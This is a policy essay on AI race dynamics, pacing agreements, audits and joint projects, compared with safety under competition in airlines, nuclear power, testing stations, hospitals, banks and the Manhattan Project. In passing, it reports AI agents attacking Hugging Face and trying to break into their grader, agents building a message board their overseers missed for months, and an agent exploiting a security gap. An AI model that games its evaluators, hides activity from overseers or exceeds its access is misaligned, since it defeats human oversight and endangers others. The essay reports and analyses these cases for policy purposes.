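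Amodei admits that Anthropic's approach has a drawback, because a company has the most influence over others when it leads, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and so draws others into both races. Mowshowitz believes the industry's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so getting every company to copy them would achieve too little. Mowshowitz also notes that job candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent.

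An outside review of Anthropic gives some idea of how good the best safety practices are. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

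Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see this material and publish such an unflattering judgement. But the review supports Mowshowitz's complaint. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve, and a race to adopt Anthropic's current practices would not stop that. The race to the top also works best for practices that companies can copy without falling behind. It works less well for slowing down, because when one company does so, its rivals gain by not following.

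### The agreement to slow down

After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts signed a public letter calling for coordinated "pacing" of AI development, and AI companies soon adopted the word. On 12 September Amodei set out a plan in the first of the two essays. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He said researchers can learn a great deal about it from today's models, so extra time would be much more useful now.

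Two developments had convinced Amodei that the time was needed. The first was that AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted group, sacrificing themselves for its success and trying to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, a forecast that rests on his personal judgement.

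The plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where there were legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

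Within nine hours, the heads of three rival developers had publicly agreed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. This surprised people who believed that competitors could never agree to slow down. But the agreement included no speed, date or penalty, so none of the companies had yet given anything up.

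The plan also might not slow development for long enough. Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If Finke's estimate that the lead is about seven months is right, the second step alone could provide at most about half of the one-year minimum. The rest would have to come from a larger lead or an agreement with China. The same would be true of a joint project that excluded China.

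David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, objected that nothing was stopping the labs from slowing down, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do it without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the whole thing was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning companies shaping the rules in their own favour. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to a few labs setting the rules for everybody.

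Sacks is right that each company could slow down alone, but as Gan's model showed, that would achieve far less than a common rule and the company would probably lose the prize. An honest company would therefore ask for a common rule before slowing down very far. So would a company that wanted to use the rule against smaller competitors, so a company's response to Sacks's dare doesn't reveal its motives. Sacrifices a company makes before there is a common rule are better evidence, which is why OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's embedded evaluators matter despite their modest scale. Gomez's objection is harder to answer, because the companies that understand frontier AI best would also profit most from rules written to suit them.

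### The antitrust suit and the White House Accord

Competition law may also discourage companies from slowing down together. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to delay the release of better models resembles one to produce less. In the paper on lab collaboration, Felstead lists agreed pauses among the most useful forms of cooperation, and limits on output among the legal dangers. Felstead also argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from working together on safety.

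The fear had some basis. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). But executives who publicly praise the same idea have not necessarily agreed to anything. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety.

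Both can be right, because one concerns what a company does alone and the other concerns agreements between rivals. A company can improve its own security, admit inspectors or pause its own training without consulting anyone. It needs legal protection only when it wants to tell a rival "we'll slow down if you do". Such conditional promises allow competitors to pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the law poses the greatest risk to the form of cooperation most recommended in race theory.

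On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and supervision by company boards. The Accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

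The Accord contains no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Six companies signed an agreement about audits 17 days after four leaders endorsed a slower pace, which is fast for an industry agreement. Audits are useful because nobody can enforce a pace without a way to observe it. But as Gan's model suggested, safety measures without a common speed limit leave most of the danger in place.

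In a second essay, in November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and announced further voluntary steps towards these measures. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also asked for federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and for compliance not to protect companies from being sued for harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees with both requests. A company seeking only to shield itself would be unlikely to make them, which is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

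OpenAI has also called for pacing through both agreements among labs and government action. But *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which OpenAI published, gives detailed proposals on cybersecurity and promises the ones on pacing for later. Companies have often been quick to agree on inspection and security, which they can describe precisely and which also protect their business, but much slower to agree on what pace of development is too fast. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, called the companies' temporary changes of pace a good first step, but said that pacing needs to be predictable and verifiable.

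### What a joint project would add to a binding rule

Competing companies have paused for a couple of weeks, copied one another's safety practices and accepted audits. No company has kept to a slower pace for months while a rival sped ahead, and no agreement has called for this, so the record doesn't establish whether companies could do it.

In Gan's model, labs under one binding rule choose the same speed as a single merged lab. If Congress passed a pacing law like the one Amodei suggests, a joint project would therefore have an advantage only where that law fell short in practice.

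Most importantly, companies regulated by law would still be competing to get ahead. Each would gain by interpreting the rules generously, hiding some progress or lobbying for a higher limit. A limit on AI improving itself would be especially easy to stretch, because inspectors would have to judge how much of a company's research its AI was doing. In a joint project, the former rivals would no longer gain by secretly outpacing one another, provided they had truly merged. Inspectors would also have only one organisation to watch.

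However, a merger would not guarantee that the people in charge knew what was happening. OpenAI owned the computers on which its agents built their message board and employed everyone who was supposed to be watching, but did not notice the board for months. The same failure could happen in a joint project, which would be a larger organisation.

When OpenAI found the security gap its agent had used in September, it could fix only its own systems, and other companies had to learn about the gap from its public report. A joint project with shared security could close such a gap everywhere at once. But if every frontier model trained in the same environment, one undiscovered gap would expose all of them, and there would be no competitor with a different design to reveal the problem.

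A law would be easier to obtain than a merger of the leading American companies. It could build on the evaluators and audits that companies have already accepted, without changing who owns the companies or employs their staff. A merger would be much harder to allow under antitrust law than a pacing agreement, because it would end all competition among the companies, including on price. Neither a law nor an American merger would bind developers in China.

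The choice therefore depends heavily on whether embedded evaluators can tell how fast a company is moving and how dangerous its models are. If they can, a binding rule might provide most of the safety that a merger of American companies could offer, while leaving several developers to compare. METR's review is a discouraging early sign, because its evaluators had unusual access to one willing company and still could not be confident that they would have detected a higher risk.

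## Competition and safety in aviation, nuclear power and other industries

Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power are the best places to measure whether safety improves when competition weakens. Researchers cannot compare the AI companies with a merged developer, but they can compare thousands of flights, inspections or months of reactor operation under more and less competition. However, none of these industries has a prize like AGI that perhaps only one firm can win, and most have had outside safety inspectors for decades.

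### Airlines before and after deregulation

Until 1978, a federal board controlled the routes and fares of American airlines. Congress then let airlines compete on both, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its authority over safety. Critics feared that airlines with lower profits would skimp on maintenance and training.

Accident rates give little support to this fear. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found that accidents per million departures kept falling after 1978, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Passengers' risk of death on domestic jets fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, compared with 54% for accidents of all kinds. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents.

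Passengers on 19 jet airlines that entered the market after deregulation faced a risk of death of about 1 in 870,000 per flight, roughly 14 times the risk on established airlines. This figure rests on only three fatal accidents, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Cheaper fares also led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous than flying. Rose considers one estimate of 1,700 fewer road deaths a year implausibly high, but notes that even a fifth of the assumed shift from driving to flying would have saved more than 300 lives a year.

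The main weakness of this evidence is the lack of a comparison group, because deregulation applied to every large airline at once. Aircraft were improving anyway, and accident rates might have fallen faster under the old rules.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the critics' reasoning more directly, using records from 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. After allowing for differences such as flight length and experience, Rose found that when an airline's operating profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7% lower. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it becomes larger and clearer when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years.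 That makes it harder to argue that good managers produce both the profits and the safety.

The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and the six largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money or closer attention from inspectors. The study measures financial pressure rather than competition, and a company can face either one without the other. Rose therefore draws no conclusion for or against deregulation.

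A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. This may be because managers are most tempted to cut safety spending when a small saving would let them reach their target. A joint AI project's funding deadlines could create the same temptation.

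### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that would have more efficient engines. American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in August 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It called the new version the 737 MAX.

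The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US House Transportation Committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in 2020, attributes a large share of the blame to competition with Airbus. Boeing wanted to match the A320neo quickly and spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present the MCAS flight-control system as a minor change, and it persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken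 more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

The committee also found serious failures of oversight. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification on its behalf, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

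Rivalry with Airbus explains why Boeing hurried, reused an old design and resisted new training, but not how the plane passed inspection. Airbus faced the same rivalry without a comparable disaster, and an independent inspector who had understood MCAS could have delayed the plane. Rivalry and weak oversight were probably both necessary for the crashes, though investigators who know the outcome can easily overestimate how clear the warnings were.

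The market eventually punished Boeing. American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, which cost the company far more than redesigning the system or training pilots in simulators would have. But airlines and passengers could not see the flaw when they bought planes and tickets, so the punishment came only after 346 people had died.

### Nuclear reactors in competitive markets

American nuclear power provides better statistical evidence, because only about half the reactors entered competitive markets. Before the late 1990s, regulated utilities with local monopolies owned all the reactors. Regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs and give it a return on its investment, however well its reactors ran. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to companies that depended on market prices.

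In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Davis and Wolfram linked these sales and the consolidation that came with them to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. The industry became more competitive and more concentrated at the same time, and the three largest companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity. In a 2011 draft, they tried to separate the effects of the two changes using 40 years of monthly records. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with about half a percentage point more output, but this estimate was uncertain, and consolidation explained little of the overall improvement.

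Exposure to market prices gave owners a strong reason to keep their reactors running. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, estimated that a typical plant made about $120,000 in profit from each additional hour of operation. At that rate, a safety problem that closed the plant for a week would cost its owner about $20 million.

The draft also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns at the reactors that utilities had sold. The decrease was not statistically significant at the usual level, but the data were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5%. The sold reactors had been running worse than the others, so they might have caught up even without being sold. Davis and Wolfram point out that states usually decided whether to open the whole electricity market rather than picking out individual reactors, which makes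 this explanation less likely.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) used a wider range of safety indicators and compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same period at those that stayed with utilities. After a sale, reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

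The improvement may be smaller than Hausman thought. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Together, these studies suggest that competitive markets did not noticeably harm reactor safety and may have improved it a little.

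Hausman (2014) also stresses that this result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. Owners do not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has less reason to pay for repairs. An AI company that expects to lose the race might likewise have little future income to protect.

The reactor studies are more informative about funding than about racing, which they do not test, since no owner gained a lasting prize by running its reactor faster than a rival's. The old utilities recovered their costs even when their reactors stood idle, and a joint AI project would probably also receive public money regardless of its performance. This funding would protect the project from the temptation to rush, but it would also remove the financial incentive reactor owners had to prevent small failures.

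### Accidents at operators without competitors

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster happened in a state-run industry with no commercial competitors. Operators in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The grid manager had delayed the test for about nine hours because the region needed power, which left it to a night shift that had not prepared. The operators let the reactor become unstable, and when they triggered the emergency shutdown, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction instead of reducing it.

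Soviet engineers had observed this effect at another plant in 1983. In its revised report on Chernobyl (1992), the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group found that the designers had promised changes but had not made them, and that operating instructions did not properly reflect the danger. It also criticised the lack of an independent regulator with real authority. Soviet plant managers and designers had no competitors, but managers still had output targets to meet and designers still had reputations to protect.

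The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, also had little competition in its region. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that the accident began with an external event, whereas Chernobyl began with a failure inside the plant. But in 2008 TEPCO's own staff had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences were designed for less than 6 metres. Managers asked for more research and did not build a higher wall.

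In 2012, the Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, its regulators and the government. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, TEPCO worried that stricter safety rules would interrupt operations at its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits.

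Tohoku Electric, another regional monopoly, ran the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre. It had built the plant more than 14 metres above sea level, and the reactors shut down safely. A utility without competitors could therefore be either cautious or negligent.

These disasters count against the idea that an organisation with no competitors will naturally put safety first. At both plants, the authorities that wanted electricity also supervised safety. The governments in a joint AI project would have a similar conflict if they funded it, wanted its benefits and appointed its inspectors. However, the disasters are not evidence that monopolies are more dangerous than competing companies. In the 1980s nearly every civilian reactor belonged to a government or a local monopoly, so any major accident would almost certainly have happened at one.

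### Pooling safety work without a merger

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, a valve stuck in the same way at a similar reactor in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but corrected it in time, and nobody gave other plants a clear warning. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and learn systematically from experience.

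American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every operator joined, but they remained separate companies with separate reactors. INPO collects reports of faults from all the plants and circulates the lessons. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies inspects and grades each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and the industry's shared insurer takes the grades into account.

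Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the operators cooperated because, after Three Mile Island, each believed that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay compensation after a major accident. In the terms of race models, much of the hazard externality now fell on the other operators, which gave them a reason to watch one another.

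INPO also needed the government's help. It had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect, before federal regulators closed the plant in 1987 because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry during the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because federal regulation became stricter in the same years and every operator was a member, which left no non-members for comparison.

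INPO kept working after almost half of American reactors moved into competitive markets, so companies do not have to merge, or even stop competing, to share safety work. But a reactor owner loses almost nothing by telling another how to maintain a valve, because its own reactor will still sell all the electricity it can produce. AI companies would be more reluctant to share, since a method for controlling a model can reveal how the model works or help a rival make a better one. An AI version of INPO would probably find it easiest to share reports of accidents and near misses, and hardest to share training details.

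### When customers want less safety

Competition can reduce safety when customers prefer a service that is less safe for everyone else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing cars that should have failed. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and might take profitable repair work elsewhere.

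About 93% of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so about 1% of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The first nearby competitor had about three times this effect, and each later one had a smaller effect than the one before. This resembles the Armstrong model, in which risk rises most when the number of teams goes from one to two.

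The main alternative explanation is that areas with many stations may simply have cleaner cars. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of police departments and universities, and found that pass rates there did not rise when other stations were nearby. The effect of competition was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made cheating easier. New stations responded to each nearby rival about four times as strongly as established stations did. This finding and the record of new airlines suggest that regulators should watch newcomers closely, since newcomers have few loyal customers and may not survive.

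Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Competition seems to account for only part of this cheating. Stations without a nearby rival also want to keep their customers, so giving every station a local monopoly would leave much of the problem in place. Having the government run the tests, as some states do, would remove the station's interest in repair work.

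Bennett and colleagues cite similar behaviour in bond rating and liver transplantation. When a third agency began competing with two established ones to rate bonds, ratings rose, because the companies that issue bonds also pay for the ratings. Liver-transplant centres in areas with more competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list.

These cases bear on the audits that AI companies accepted in the White House Accord. If companies can choose and pay their own private auditors, an auditor that fails a model may lose the customer to a more lenient auditor. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors or paying them from a common fund. A joint project would not necessarily avoid the problem, because an auditor with only one possible client might be even more reluctant to offend it.

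Competition does not always encourage misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes research by Jie Chen and colleagues comparing American companies that faced different degrees of competition. Companies facing more competition committed less misconduct, spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts suddenly increased foreign competition, which makes a causal explanation more plausible, although a tariff cut may change an industry in other ways. The effect was strongest where managers had more reason to neglect their duties. However, researchers can usually count only the misconduct that someone discovers.

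Theory also allows for both results. Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market with many small firms is not necessarily prone to misconduct, for example if firms respond to new competitors by specialising instead of competing for the same customers.

### Hospitals and banks

England's National Health Service has tried competition under two sets of rules. Under the first, in the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and could negotiate prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals in more competitive areas had shorter waiting times but higher death rates after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see waiting times but had little information about deaths, so hospitals apparently shortened waits at the expense of the quality of care.

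From 2006, patients could choose among several hospitals for planned treatment, at government-fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential competitors nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the change. A 10% fall in its measure of market concentration was associated with about 3% fewer deaths after heart attacks, and costs did not rise. Critics objected that heart-attack patients don't choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to a suitable one nearby. The researchers used these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, which is reasonable but leaves the explanation for the improvement uncertain.

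Banking is closer to AI in one respect, because the failure of one bank can bring down others. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether competition makes such failures more likely. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks took more risks once competition had reduced the future profits they could expect from their protected position, because they had less to lose by failing. Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) argued instead that less competition increases risk, because banks charge higher interest and borrowers take bigger risks to afford it.

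International evidence has not settled the dispute. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) used data on 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. They found fewer banking crises where a few banks held most of the assets, but more where regulations restricted competition. Both can be true because a country with a few large banks may still let new banks compete with them. The number of firms is therefore a poor measure of competitive pressure. Countries also differ in many ways that affect both their banks and their crises, so these correlations are weak evidence about cause.

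### What determines the effect of competition

The studies do not support a general rule that competition makes an industry more or less safe. Much of the variation in their findings is consistent with differences in what customers want and can see, how firms set prices, and who checks the firms' work.

| Industry | What buyers want and can see | Prices | Who checks | Where competition was greater |
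|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Want safety, but see little besides crashes | Free after 1978 | Federal inspectors | No clear harm overall, possibly more risk at new airlines |
| US reactors | Buy the same electricity whatever the plant's safety | Market prices at sold reactors | Federal inspectors and INPO | No clear harm, possibly some improvement |
| Emissions tests | Want a pass and can see the result | Fixed | Private stations, with state audits | More lenient tests |
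| English hospitals in the 1990s | Want good care, but see waiting times more easily than deaths | Negotiated | Little outside inspection | More heart-attack deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Want good care and have more information | Fixed | National inspectors | Fewer heart-attack deaths |
| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to check | Mostly free | Government supervisors | Disputed |

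When prices are fixed, firms compete on whatever else their customers value. In English hospitals that was better care, but at New York's test stations it was illegal leniency, so fixed prices alone do not make competition safe. Where firms set their own prices and buyers cannot see safety, firms can reduce safety to cut prices or improve something more visible. Reactor owners' customers could not judge safety either, but the owners had a reason to be careful because regulators could close a dangerous plant and stop its income.

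Some evidence also suggests that inspection itself helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later reported fewer safety events. The result holds under many statistical controls, though reactors with long reviews may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture.

Customers of frontier AI companies can often tell whether a model gives wrong answers, leaks their data or breaks their software, so competition should encourage companies to fix these problems. Customers are much less able to judge whether a model might escape human control, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Some customers also want fewer restrictions, as the drivers in New York did. AI companies set their own prices, and most outside inspectors still work at the companies' invitation. If AI follows the pattern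 in these industries, competition could make products more reliable but do little to prevent a catastrophe, or even make one more likely.

A joint project would remove the pressure to relax restrictions to win customers, but it would not by itself supply the independent inspector that safety depended on in most of these industries. The histories of Boeing, TEPCO and American nuclear power suggest that several companies with strong inspection would be safer than a merged project with weak inspection.

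### Disasters too rare to measure

Even the best of these studies measure small failures and assume that they indicate the risk of large ones. Hausman admits that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, which matters most, cannot be measured directly. If each of America's 103 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident each year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90%. If competition doubled each reactor's risk, the chance would still be about 81%. Ten years without a severe accident would therefore give a regulator almost no evidence about whether the risk had doubled.

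Small failures can also have different causes from large ones. A nuclear plant with few fires and emergency shutdowns may still have a sea wall that is too low. An AI company could reduce everyday errors every year without learning whether its models would behave well once they had a chance to take control.

Airlines became very safe partly because investigators studied thousands of accidents and near misses, and manufacturers and regulators corrected the causes one at a time. However terrible a crash was, the rest of the industry survived and could learn from it. AI developers can learn the same way from contained failures such as the attack on Hugging Face, but they could not count on doing so after a permanent loss of control. Neither competing companies nor a joint project could therefore rely on learning from accidents as airlines did.

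## Whether past projects without a close rival stopped for danger

Supporters of a joint AI project expect its leaders to stop for danger because no rival would overtake them if they did. A few organisations have dominated their fields when people inside or close to them recognised a danger in time to act. Their decisions are the closest evidence of how a joint project would respond to danger, although all of these organisations had some competitors.

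### The Manhattan Project

The United States, with help from Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 in the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The scientists could raise objections, but only Groves and his superiors, up to the president, could stop the work.

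In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that might spread the reaction around the world. The physicist Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once, but Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior scientists, reportedly told Oppenheimer that all work should stop if there were even a slight chance of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark attributed to Compton that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis".

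To check, the physicists compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses exceed the gains, the reaction dies out. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

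The scientists took the danger seriously enough to investigate it, and Compton had said in advance what result should stop the project. But the scientists who checked were also building the bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that they told civilian leaders about the question. Because the result was reassuring, nobody knows whether the project would have stopped if they had put the chance at, say, one in a thousand.

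The project also continued at full speed after it turned out to have no close rival. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, but the Allies did not know this. Groves sent an intelligence mission to find out, and by November 1944 its head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The first American test came eight months later.

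Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left on moral grounds. He had come to Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944. In the museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that fear of a German bomb was his only reason for working on an American one. He had become convinced that Germany could not do the same in the middle of a war after seeing how much money and labour the Americans needed.

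When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief conceded the file was worthless but forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He said he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Because he kept his real reason secret, his departure could not warn or persuade anyone.

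Rotblat gathered other scientists' reasons for staying from conversations before and long after he left. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and the scientists who gave it wanted to postpone any debate until after the test. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that the majority had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

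Early in 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to ask why they were still building the bomb when victory in Europe looked certain. In *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, he recalled that Oppenheimer warned him the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, then came and dominated the discussion. Oppenheimer pointed out that governments would meet in April to organise the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing that atomic bombs were possible. The group of about 20 agreed to finish and demonstrate the bomb, partly because they suspected that the army would otherwise keep it secret. Wilson later called this a "rationalization". The UN conference ended in June, three weeks before the first test, and work on the bomb continued.

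The threat of a German bomb had never been the project leaders' only reason for building one. Rotblat heard Groves say in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Germany was also still fighting the Allies after it had stopped competing to build a bomb. In Time's *Historical Notes: The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves recalls that on 30 December 1944, with the Allied offensive bogged down, President Roosevelt was willing to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. In IEER's *Always the Target*, the chemist Glenn Seaborg recalls that the scientists, too, had expected Germany to be the target. By the summer of 1945 the project also had a deadline, because Groves wanted a successful test before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July.

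The project therefore did not continue simply out of inertia, and a government at war might reasonably have wanted the bomb whatever Germany was doing. But the scientists who had joined only to beat Germany had no vote on whether to continue, and security rules made it hard for them to discuss the question.

### The space shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles and 14 astronauts after engineers had raised concerns about the faults that destroyed them. It had raced the Soviet Union to the Moon in the 1960s, but by the 1980s it was mainly trying to make spaceflight routine. When Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA still had some competition from the Soviet programme and from Europe's Ariane rocket, which launched commercial satellites. The Soviet rivalry had ended by the time Columbia broke up in 2003, so that accident is better evidence on whether a project without a close rival stops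 for danger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Challenger's booster rockets against hot gas. In 1982, NASA classified these seals as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After one failed in 1985, NASA formally barred further launches until it resolved the problem, but the booster project's manager waived the bar for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who approved the seventh flight, Challenger's last, didn't know about the bar or the waivers.

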